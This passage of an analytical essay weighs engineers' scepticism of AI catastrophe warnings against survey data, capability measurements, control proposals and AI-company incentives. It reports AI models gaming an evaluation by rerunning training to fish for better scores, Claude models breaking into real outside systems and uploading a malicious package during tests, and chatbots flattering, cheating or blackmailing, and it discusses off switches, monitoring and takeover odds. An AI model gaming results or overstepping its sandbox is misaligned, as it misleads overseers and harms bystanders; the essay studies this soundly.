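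The UCL survey had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey. Of the researchers UCL invited, 7.6% started the form and 5.3% finished it, compared with 15% and 14% for AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6% as the UCL response rate, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which is roughly the share whose answers the UCL team analysed. AI Impacts paid its respondents, but UCL offered no payment. None of this shows which way the UCL results might lean, because worried and unworried researchers could both have reasons to ignore the email.

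Some sceptics do decline these surveys on principle, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts invited people who had declined its next survey to explain why. Twelve replied, and two mentioned the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve replies are far too few to measure how much such refusals affect the results.

### Newer panels of experts

That next survey took place in 2024. In its reply to critics, published on 31 October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon". Two other projects have produced newer estimates, but neither used a broad sample of AI researchers.

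For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasoning in between. They asked about both likelihood and concern, which the older surveys had covered separately.

Experts rated "dangerous capabilities" as the risk most likely to cause a catastrophe, giving a 21.5% chance that AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying would cause one by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. When asked for their top three concerns, however, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), and dangerous capabilities dropped to joint fourth. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only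 twentieth by severity. The rankings differ partly because experts rated likelihood only within their own specialities but could choose any risk as a concern. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was also likely to be more worried than AI researchers in general, since its members were risk specialists and some had put themselves forward.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two possible futures:

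| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20% in one study and at 1% or less in the other, probably mostly because the studies defined catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires about 800 million deaths, so one person could give both answers without contradiction.

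A single p(doom) combines a view of how soon powerful AI will arrive with a view of how dangerous it would be. In the table, the risk by 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. An engineer who says 2% and a researcher who says 10% may therefore agree about the danger and disagree only about whether powerful AI is coming soon.

Experts have come to expect faster AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The median answer was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Researchers surveyed in 2023 or 2024 expected slower progress than has since occurred. AI Impacts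 asked almost identical questions again in 2024, but those answers, still unpublished in October 2025, also predate the newest systems.

### Experts and the public

Researchers and the public broadly agree about AI's harms but disagree about its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents' answers with those from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups' top three choices from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. But 36% of the public said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries, so the comparison is loose.

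Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in the United States. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 experts, all surveyed in 2024. The experts were authors or speakers at AI conferences whose work related to AI, so not all of them built AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

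| Area | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The gap between experts and the public is 50 points for jobs and two points for elections. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel directly about harm to relationships, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful ones.

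Experts and the public differ more sharply in their general feelings about AI. In Pew's 2024 data, reported by eWeek, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the public's figure had fallen to 9%, while 52% were more concerned than excited. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%. Among experts, that share was 39% in 2024, and Pew has not published a newer figure.

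Many AI researchers see both high benefits and high risks in AI. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them, along with members of the public, by their views of AI's risks and benefits. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, 40.9% of the scientists saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. The largest group among the public, at 45.9%, had what Bao and colleagues call an ambiguous view.

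Researchers can also take the risks seriously while thinking that other people worry for bad reasons. Of the 671 people AI Impacts asked in 2023, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Anyone who heard only that opinion from a researcher might wrongly assume that the researcher thought the risk was close to zero.

Experts are more pessimistic than the public on some measures. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a single event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So many people who dislike AI's effect on daily life think a large accident is less likely than enthusiastic specialists do. One plausible reason is that experts expect AI to become much more capable, which could bring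 both better medicine and worse disasters. In the institute's forecasts, they usually predict faster progress than the public does.

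## The view that doubt comes from engineering knowledge

The explanation of engineers' doubt that flatters them most is that they know something the people issuing the warnings have missed. People who build software for a living have seen impressive demonstrations take years to become dependable products, or never become dependable at all. In *The Complexity of Simplicity* (Nielsen, 2026), the blogger Jim Nielsen quotes the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks a technical education should mainly give people "humility that anything works at all". An engineer who has learned that humility may find it hard to believe that a machine would outwit humanity at the first attempt.

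Three software engineers have made this case in public talks. Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, spoke in Zagreb in October 2016 and published the text as *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). The website Boing Boing was still sharing it a decade later, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). Grady Booch, an IBM engineer who helped create the software design notation UML, gave a TED talk in 2016 called *Don't fear superintelligent AI*. Cantrill, who co-founded the computer maker Oxide, gave a talk called *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023).

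*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of the case. They expect AI to spread gradually and people to manage it much as they managed electricity and the internet. They are AI researchers rather than working software engineers, but they base much of their argument on how engineers make dangerous systems safe.

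These doubters mostly accept that a machine could think. Cegłowski grants that minds are physical and that nothing obvious caps intelligence at the human level. He and the others dispute what would happen after such a machine was built.

### Intelligence and the physical world

Cantrill observes that in most extinction stories the AI has to make something, such as a new bioweapon or molecular machines. Making things is engineering, and he argues that engineering takes more than intelligence, using the bugs that nearly destroyed his company as examples.

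One of Oxide's early computers would not start. Its processor kept resetting after 1.25 seconds, although the chip maker's test tool showed that the power supply was excellent. After weeks of nearly blind experiments, the engineers found that the voltage regulator was setting the right voltage but, because of a firmware bug, never sent the processor confirmation. In another case, a network card worked reliably only if the computer reset it twice. Other manufacturers' start-up firmware had been doing this for generations, so nobody knew the card needed it.

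In these cases the documentation was wrong or didn't cover the problem, so even a very intelligent person relying on it would have felt confident and still got stuck. Cantrill concludes that "intelligence alone does not solve problems like this" and credits his team's resilience, teamwork and curiosity. Cegłowski makes the same point by joking that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. He adds that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island.

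The stories show that thought without experiment is not enough. But Oxide's engineers overcame the bugs by trying things and looking at the results, and AI agents do the same when they run code, read the error and try again. An AI system without hands could pay or deceive people to do physical work for it. Unlike the chip designers on their island, it would also start in a world that already has factories and laboratories. Cantrill's argument is strongest against the idea that a superintelligence could design a nanomachine by reasoning alone and have it work the first time. The argument is much weaker against the risk of AI systems breaking into computers, where there is little physical detail to get wrong, or of a permanent loss of control that kills nobody.

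Cantrill also said in 2023 that AI "cannot engineer autonomously". Later results contradict this for software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

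An engineer would have reason to be suspicious of the exact number of hours in that measurement, but the rapid improvement looks real. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

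The sceptics' better objection is that METR's longest horizons come from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models learn such tasks well because companies can train them with automatic marking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which takes judgment, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised.

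Evidence from work inside companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that people extrapolate from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet take over those tasks.

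The integration argument still holds, but more narrowly than it did in 2023. AI models can now do long stretches of engineering alone when success is easy to check. They do much worse when they have to decide what is worth doing or whether a result is good, and a plan to take control of the world would involve many such decisions.

### From ability to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the integration problem makes AI slow to spread. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people and firms using those products. Methods can improve quickly, but use spreads over decades because organisations have to change how they work and mistakes can do serious harm.

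Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that came too late to help. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could let them learn by crashing, whereas AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours. They call this the "capability-reliability gap".

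If they are right, people will have years to notice trouble before AI runs anything vital. The most direct reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress. The group disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that it faces strict speed limits.

Software development gives evidence for both sides. In the Devographics surveys, the share of code that web developers produced with AI roughly doubled in one year, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Yet, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, few developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used AI on live systems, where an error would take a service down.

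However, slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives little protection if the danger begins inside an AI company. A frontier lab can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator.

### Bottlenecks in self-improvement

In the classic version of the risk argument, an AI system improves itself, the better system improves itself faster, and it soon becomes far more capable than people. Cegłowski objects that he can't find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the process until he is the world's best neurosurgeon. He argues that a trained neural network is similarly interconnected, with "no place to recursively tweak" it short of retraining it on more data. He also expects a young AI to need years of contact with the world, at human speed, before it can do much.

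This was a reasonable description of AI in 2016, but it describes a single program modifying itself. People now worry about a process within a company, in which AI models write code, run experiments and analyse results, and the company uses what it learns to train the next model. The models need no special access to their own parts, and retraining on more data is a step in the process rather than an obstacle to it.

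The bottleneck argument has a stronger form, which programmers know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the research work *s* times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI took over 80% of the work of AI research and did it ten times faster, research as a whole would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only five times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. That 20% might be waiting for experiments to finish, buying chips or choosing which idea to pursue. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement takes off.

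The law becomes less reassuring as AI becomes able to do more of the work. If models took over 95% of the work instead of 80%, the maximum speedup would rise from five times to 20 times. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the human share is shrinking, and two investigations in late 2026 are relevant to that question.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tests whether models can invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The human method trains a model partly on its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips, with no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown. Fable 5's method didn't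 improve performance.

Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training still could not fully match its results, which suggests that carrying out a research idea remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. Both of the original models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well by chance, so a human researcher would have had to check everything. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

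METR's findings are much harder to reconcile with the sceptics' view. METR estimated that research at Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

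METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. It also discloses that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

The two findings are compatible. Epoch AI asked models to complete a whole research project alone, while METR estimated how much faster people work with the models' help. A laboratory could double its pace without any model that can replace a scientist. Epoch AI also tested one human method and a few models. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Cegłowski's claim that self-improvement has nowhere to start is now very weak. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of a gradual process fits what has happened so far. But their case for safety relies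 heavily on having time to adapt, and a gradual process at twice the speed leaves half as much.

### Monitoring and the off switch

Booch ended his argument with the reassurance that "we can always unplug them", which most programmers will have already thought of. Software runs on machines that people own, with logs and permissions, and somebody is on call when it goes wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop the thought properly. They agree that AI will keep becoming more capable, and they separate that from its having *power*, meaning the ability to change the world around it. Many safety researchers expect capable systems to gain power and so concentrate on giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in that and would rather stop the systems from gaining power. They suggest tools that engineers already use:

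- Access controls that give a system only the permissions its task requires.
- Circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold.
- Actions that people can reverse, and simpler programs that watch the complicated ones.

They also think that a badly behaved system would never be given an important role, because it would first have to behave well in minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

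The usual reply is that a capable enough system could behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI to help people detect it. That phrase may not reassure working engineers. Cegłowski complained that his own industry "can't even build a secure webcam", and every control on the list is software or depends on software.

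The off switch has limits that operations staff know well. They can unplug a server if they know which one it is and nothing vital depends on it, but they can't stop a worm that way once it has spread to a million strangers' computers. Nor can a bank shut down its payment system for a week whenever it starts behaving oddly.

In the summer of 2026 some of these controls failed. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings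 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

These incidents only partly support each side. The models did not try to gain power for themselves, and nothing close to a catastrophe followed. They harmed bystanders while pursuing the task people had set, which is closer to the robot stealing paperclips than to a machine waiting for the right moment to act. Monitoring was also useful, because it let Anthropic reconstruct what had happened.

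But the isolation failed because of a wrong setting, at a company that employs many specialists in this problem. The incidents also weaken the claim that testing will filter out bad systems, because the harm occurred during the tests. Testing protects people only if the test environment is separate from the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is still sensible, and their advice to harden the systems that an AI might attack looks better after these incidents. Booch's version, that people can *always* pull the plug, assumes that somebody notices in time, but nobody stopped these incidents before outside systems were broken into.

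### Arguments that nobody can test

Engineers trust what they can run and test. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun, interesting and impossible to test by experiment with the technology of 2016. He distrusted anyone who followed a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and felt sure it was right.

The most developed version of this complaint is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, the safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, an AI company, and say that critics accuse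 their work of threatening the world.

Barnett and colleagues ask that the theory predict something about today's models that could turn out false. They don't demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence first, which would be unreasonable. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it was trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They add that when a chatbot does misbehave, it does so in human rather than alien ways, by flattering, cheating or blackmailing.

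One commenter on the essay replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so the theory predicts their absence now. That is logically sound, but it means that a friendly chatbot isn't much evidence against the theory or for it.

However, some of the claims that make up the warning can be tested. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model scored around 12 hours, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her prediction was much too low. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to that prediction, though it comes from a different and harder set of tasks. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also projected, with dates, how much AI would speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues calculate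 from METR's estimate that actual progress is five months ahead of that projection.

These successes support the warning's claim about speed. But a person could forecast every benchmark correctly and still be wrong that AI systems will turn on people. The evidence for the claim about goals is thinner and more mixed. Barnett and colleagues hold that the most plausible dangers are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tasks. Unauthorised entry into other people's computers has gained a precedent since they wrote, so by their standard it now belongs on the list.

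Doubters have also made testable claims. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI meaningfully outperformed them at either, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how much power it could gain.

They also state the complaint about evidence more carefully. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, which means that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that more research could settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where no amount of observation will remove most of the uncertainty.

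The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that a speculative risk deserves less attention. Astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by pointing more telescopes at the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal, so on this point they differ from worried researchers mainly over what else to do in the meantime.

### Too weak to be dangerous, or too unreliable to trust

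Most of the engineering case rests on the observation that software often fails. Like distrust of coding assistants, this observation can support either the conclusion that AI is too weak to take over anything or the opposite conclusion that it is too unreliable to trust with power.

In a section of his talk headed "The Argument From Slavic Pessimism", Cegłowski asks how an industry that builds nothing right could write a flawless moral code for a machine that rewrites itself, when its makers would have only one chance. He offers this as a reason to doubt the superintelligence story, without separating that from the question of what would happen if anyone built such a machine. On that question, his argument is a reason to expect disaster, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with nearly all of it.

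The computer scientist David Parnas faced the same question in 1985 and was alarmed. He was among the most respected figures in software engineering and had worked on military software for years. He joined a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield of sensors and weapons that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight. He resigned within weeks and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

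Parnas argued that tests reveal less about software than about physical structures. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will almost certainly hold nine, so engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. A program has an enormous number of possible states, and one that works in a million of them may fail completely in the next. Programmers therefore make large systems dependable by using them for years and fixing the errors they find. This would not work for the missile shield. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear war or know in advance what weapons and tricks the enemy would use, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix a bug. Parnas also did not expect the AI of the time to solve the problem, because its programs were developed by trial and error and behaved in ways that were hard to predict.

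He concluded that the country could never have good reason to rely on the system. Others on the panel disagreed and reported that a looser design, with many parts that could fight independently, would make the software feasible. The full system was never built, so neither view was tested in combat.

Parnas's case shows that deep knowledge of how software fails can produce alarm as easily as calm. It is no evidence that AI will rebel or kill everyone, and he did not claim that the missile shield's software would. But his reasoning has the same structure as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the safeguards must work the first time, in conditions that nobody can rehearse. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages in which it can resist control a little but not a lot, so people will be able to find and repair the errors. The two sides disagree about whether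 AI resembles the missile shield or ordinary software, and knowing a lot about bugs doesn't settle that question.

The difference between Parnas's alarm and Cegłowski's calm comes mainly from how the software gets its power. The government was going to give the missile shield control of weapons, so any fault in it was dangerous. In the takeover story, an AI system has to seize control from people who resist, and its faults protect them by making it more likely to fail. If a takeover plan has 20 steps and the system succeeds at each of them 90% of the time, it completes the whole plan about 12% of the time. Many engineers' confidence rests on this arithmetic, which is correct but depends on a high error rate. If the success rate per step rises to 99%, the plan works about 82% of the time, and a system that can retry failed steps does better still, so the protection can disappear quite suddenly.

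When people hand power to AI, frequent errors make it more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to prevent most reckless delegation, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They note that the self-driving companies with the worst safety records mostly lost out to competitors. However, they say that with social media, the harm was hard to trace to the product, competition pushed companies away from safety, and regulators were slow. Their analysis also excludes military AI, the kind of system that worried Parnas.

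A model can be both capable and unreliable. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests were able to break into real systems, but they misjudged whether those systems were real. Getting in took skill that a weaker model would have lacked, though a more reliable model would presumably have stopped. Engineers who say that AI "still makes stupid mistakes" are therefore describing part of what went wrong.

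### What a developer's experience covers

Building software teaches people much more about some steps in the risk argument than others. Developers know most about the gap between a demonstration and a product, which bears on how soon highly capable AI might work outside the laboratory. They also know how often a program does what somebody wrote instead of what they meant. That experience supports the warning that AI systems could end up with goals nobody chose, although people rarely mention it when they cite engineers as sceptics. Staff who run live services know how people come to ignore alarms and how permissions accumulate. Their knowledge bears on whether anyone would stop a misbehaving system in time, and it does not clearly suggest that someone would.

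Ordinary programming teaches much less about the inside of a trained model. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so there is no faulty line to find, and years of debugging give little feel for what the model will do in a new situation. Most bugs also don't adapt to avoid being found. Security engineers have more relevant experience because they work against opponents who do adapt, so a web developer's confidence about an intelligent adversary deserves less weight than theirs. Engineers have no special expertise in whether governments would cooperate in a crisis or how hard it is to make a pathogen. Cantrill acknowledged this, saying that he couldn't really speak to bioweapons.

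Engineers' experience with AI also goes out of date. An engineer whose opinion of AI dates from the tools of 2024 has missed the rise in METR's time horizon from under an hour to more than a day. Engineers' judgment is good because they find out quickly when they are wrong, usually the same afternoon. Stenberg, for instance, could check the AI-assisted vulnerability reports that his project received. Engineers can't check their judgment this way when the question is about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

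Even the best engineering case is about what will probably happen. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as an account of the median outcome and do not estimate the probability of the alternatives. A reader could accept their whole account as the most likely future and still agree with the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

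## The view that doubt comes from distrust of AI companies

Engineers who can't test a claim about future AI can still ask who profits if people believe it. Some of the most serious warnings come from companies that sell the technology. One of them, Anthropic, began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial share sale. An engineer used to vendors' demonstrations may hear a warning that a product could end the world as a claim that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

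### Fear as advertising

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, made this argument in 2023 in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described AI's bad case as "lights out for all of us". She asked why anyone would talk that way about their own company's work, and answered that "the paranoia is the marketing". She also quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who says that a company selling fearsome power needn't worry about scaring customers off.

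Warnings of catastrophic risk could benefit an AI company by advertising its product and attracting investors and ambitious staff. Governments that believe the warnings may write rules that a rich company can afford to follow and a new competitor can't. A public preoccupied with extinction may also give less attention to layoffs and surveillance. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence, because a warning that attracts investors might not distract the public, and one that leads to regulation might cost the company more than it gains.

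The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2021) coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but predicts terrible results instead of wonderful ones. Such criticism was often about social media. Critics who warned that Facebook could control people's minds were repeating what Facebook wanted advertisers to believe. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about a "mind-control ray", the exaggerated power over shoppers that Doctorow thinks Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors.

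Vinsel was complaining about critics, many of whom had nothing to sell and believed what they wrote. The marketing argument applies his complaint to the companies and adds an intention to profit. An engineer can accept the complaint without assuming that intention, by thinking that Anthropic's staff sincerely overestimate what they have built.

Both versions assume the claims are exaggerated. If Facebook could have controlled minds, the people who said so would have been giving a useful warning, even though it also helped Facebook's sales. Calling a claim criti-hype therefore requires first judging how capable the technology is.

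### Models held back as too dangerous

Suspicion is strongest when a company announces a model but declines to release it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. The company released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and the episode became a standard joke among programmers.

Anthropic delayed its model Mythos in 2026, and Daniel Stenberg, the curl developer, judged the surrounding hype to be mainly marketing. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists the delay among decisions that made the company safer at a real commercial cost, in an October exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

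The delay alone can't show who is right. A company loses money every month it keeps a product off sale, but limiting a model to a few customers can also build its reputation more than advertising could. An engineer would learn more by running the model, but a restricted release prevents that. The problem is worse for models that a company keeps to itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses two internal models that Anthropic mentioned in its August 2026 report on catastrophic risks. Outsiders had to rely on the company's description of them.

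Some programmers distrust the whole idea of a safety-minded AI company. Anthropic has described itself as a company that fears its own technology and builds it anyway. In December 2025 kouteiheika, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, responded by sarcastically asking what could be safer than helping the Pentagon and the data company Palantir to kill people. The commenter thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolise AI behind closed doors. The comment drew 97 replies, though that doesn't show how many programmers agree.

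This fear is similar to one that specialists hold. The risk experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues chose the centralisation of power more often than almost any other concern. The commenter rejects the company's account of the danger but fears a different large danger, which a survey limited to extinction would not record.

Mistral, a French competitor of Anthropic, uses similar language in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), objecting to a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral publishes its models for customers to modify, so it has a commercial reason to say this. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to praise caution.

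### The forecast about 90% of code

Engineers who distrust AI companies often cite a forecast that they could check against their own work. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Because this forecast was about usefulness rather than danger, and Anthropic sells a coding assistant, it is a better example of possible sales talk than most warnings about extinction.

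The six months ended in September 2025. A month later, Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) described a very different situation. One engineer, Colton Voege, found AI useful for small, single-use tools but had seen no lasting gain in his efficiency. An engineer at Amazon was redoing a project by hand after a senior colleague's AI tools had produced a "messy blob of code". Boris Cherny, who ran Anthropic's coding product, said that it wrote "most code" at the company but declined to give a percentage.

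Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. September was 18 months after the forecast and a year after the latest date predicted, although the company may have passed 90% somewhat earlier.

Whether the forecast has now come true depends on what Amodei meant by "the code". If he meant Anthropic's code, it came true later than he predicted. If he meant software in general, as most people assumed, he was far off. Even in early 2026, web developers in the Devographics survey produced only a little over half of their code with AI, though the share may have risen since.

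The forecast also didn't mean that AI would do 90% of an engineer's job. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and an AI model adds 900, the model's share is 90%. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so much of the rise in Claude's share could have come from extra code. People there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In the Michigan Public article, Simon Willison, an independent developer, had thought it plausible that AI could write a high percentage of code and expected that at least as many people as before would still have to be involved.

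An engineer can fairly conclude that Amodei's dates run early, since this forecast took up to three times as long as the latest limit he gave. But tripling the timelines in the companies' other forecasts would only move a danger expected in two years to six, which is still soon. The record gives much less reason to think that what they forecast will never happen. Some forecasts also turn out to be too cautious, as Ajeya Cotra's prediction for 2026 did.

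Many software engineers also have a reason for distrust that most of the public lacks, because they have had these forecasts imposed on them at work. The Amazon engineer described managers pushing AI into every part of the job and treating anyone who didn't become more efficient as doing something wrong. Amazon replied that it does not mandate AI use. Two engineers at a San Francisco startup reportedly lost their jobs for not using a coding tool enough. Someone whose boss repeats the industry's promises, and who has to clean up the results, may well start to discount everything the industry says, including the warnings.

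### Evidence against the marketing argument

Warnings of catastrophic risk from AI are older than the AI companies. Alan Turing, who had no product to sell, said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Some founders seem to have started their companies partly because they believed the warnings, though the companies could still be exploiting them now.

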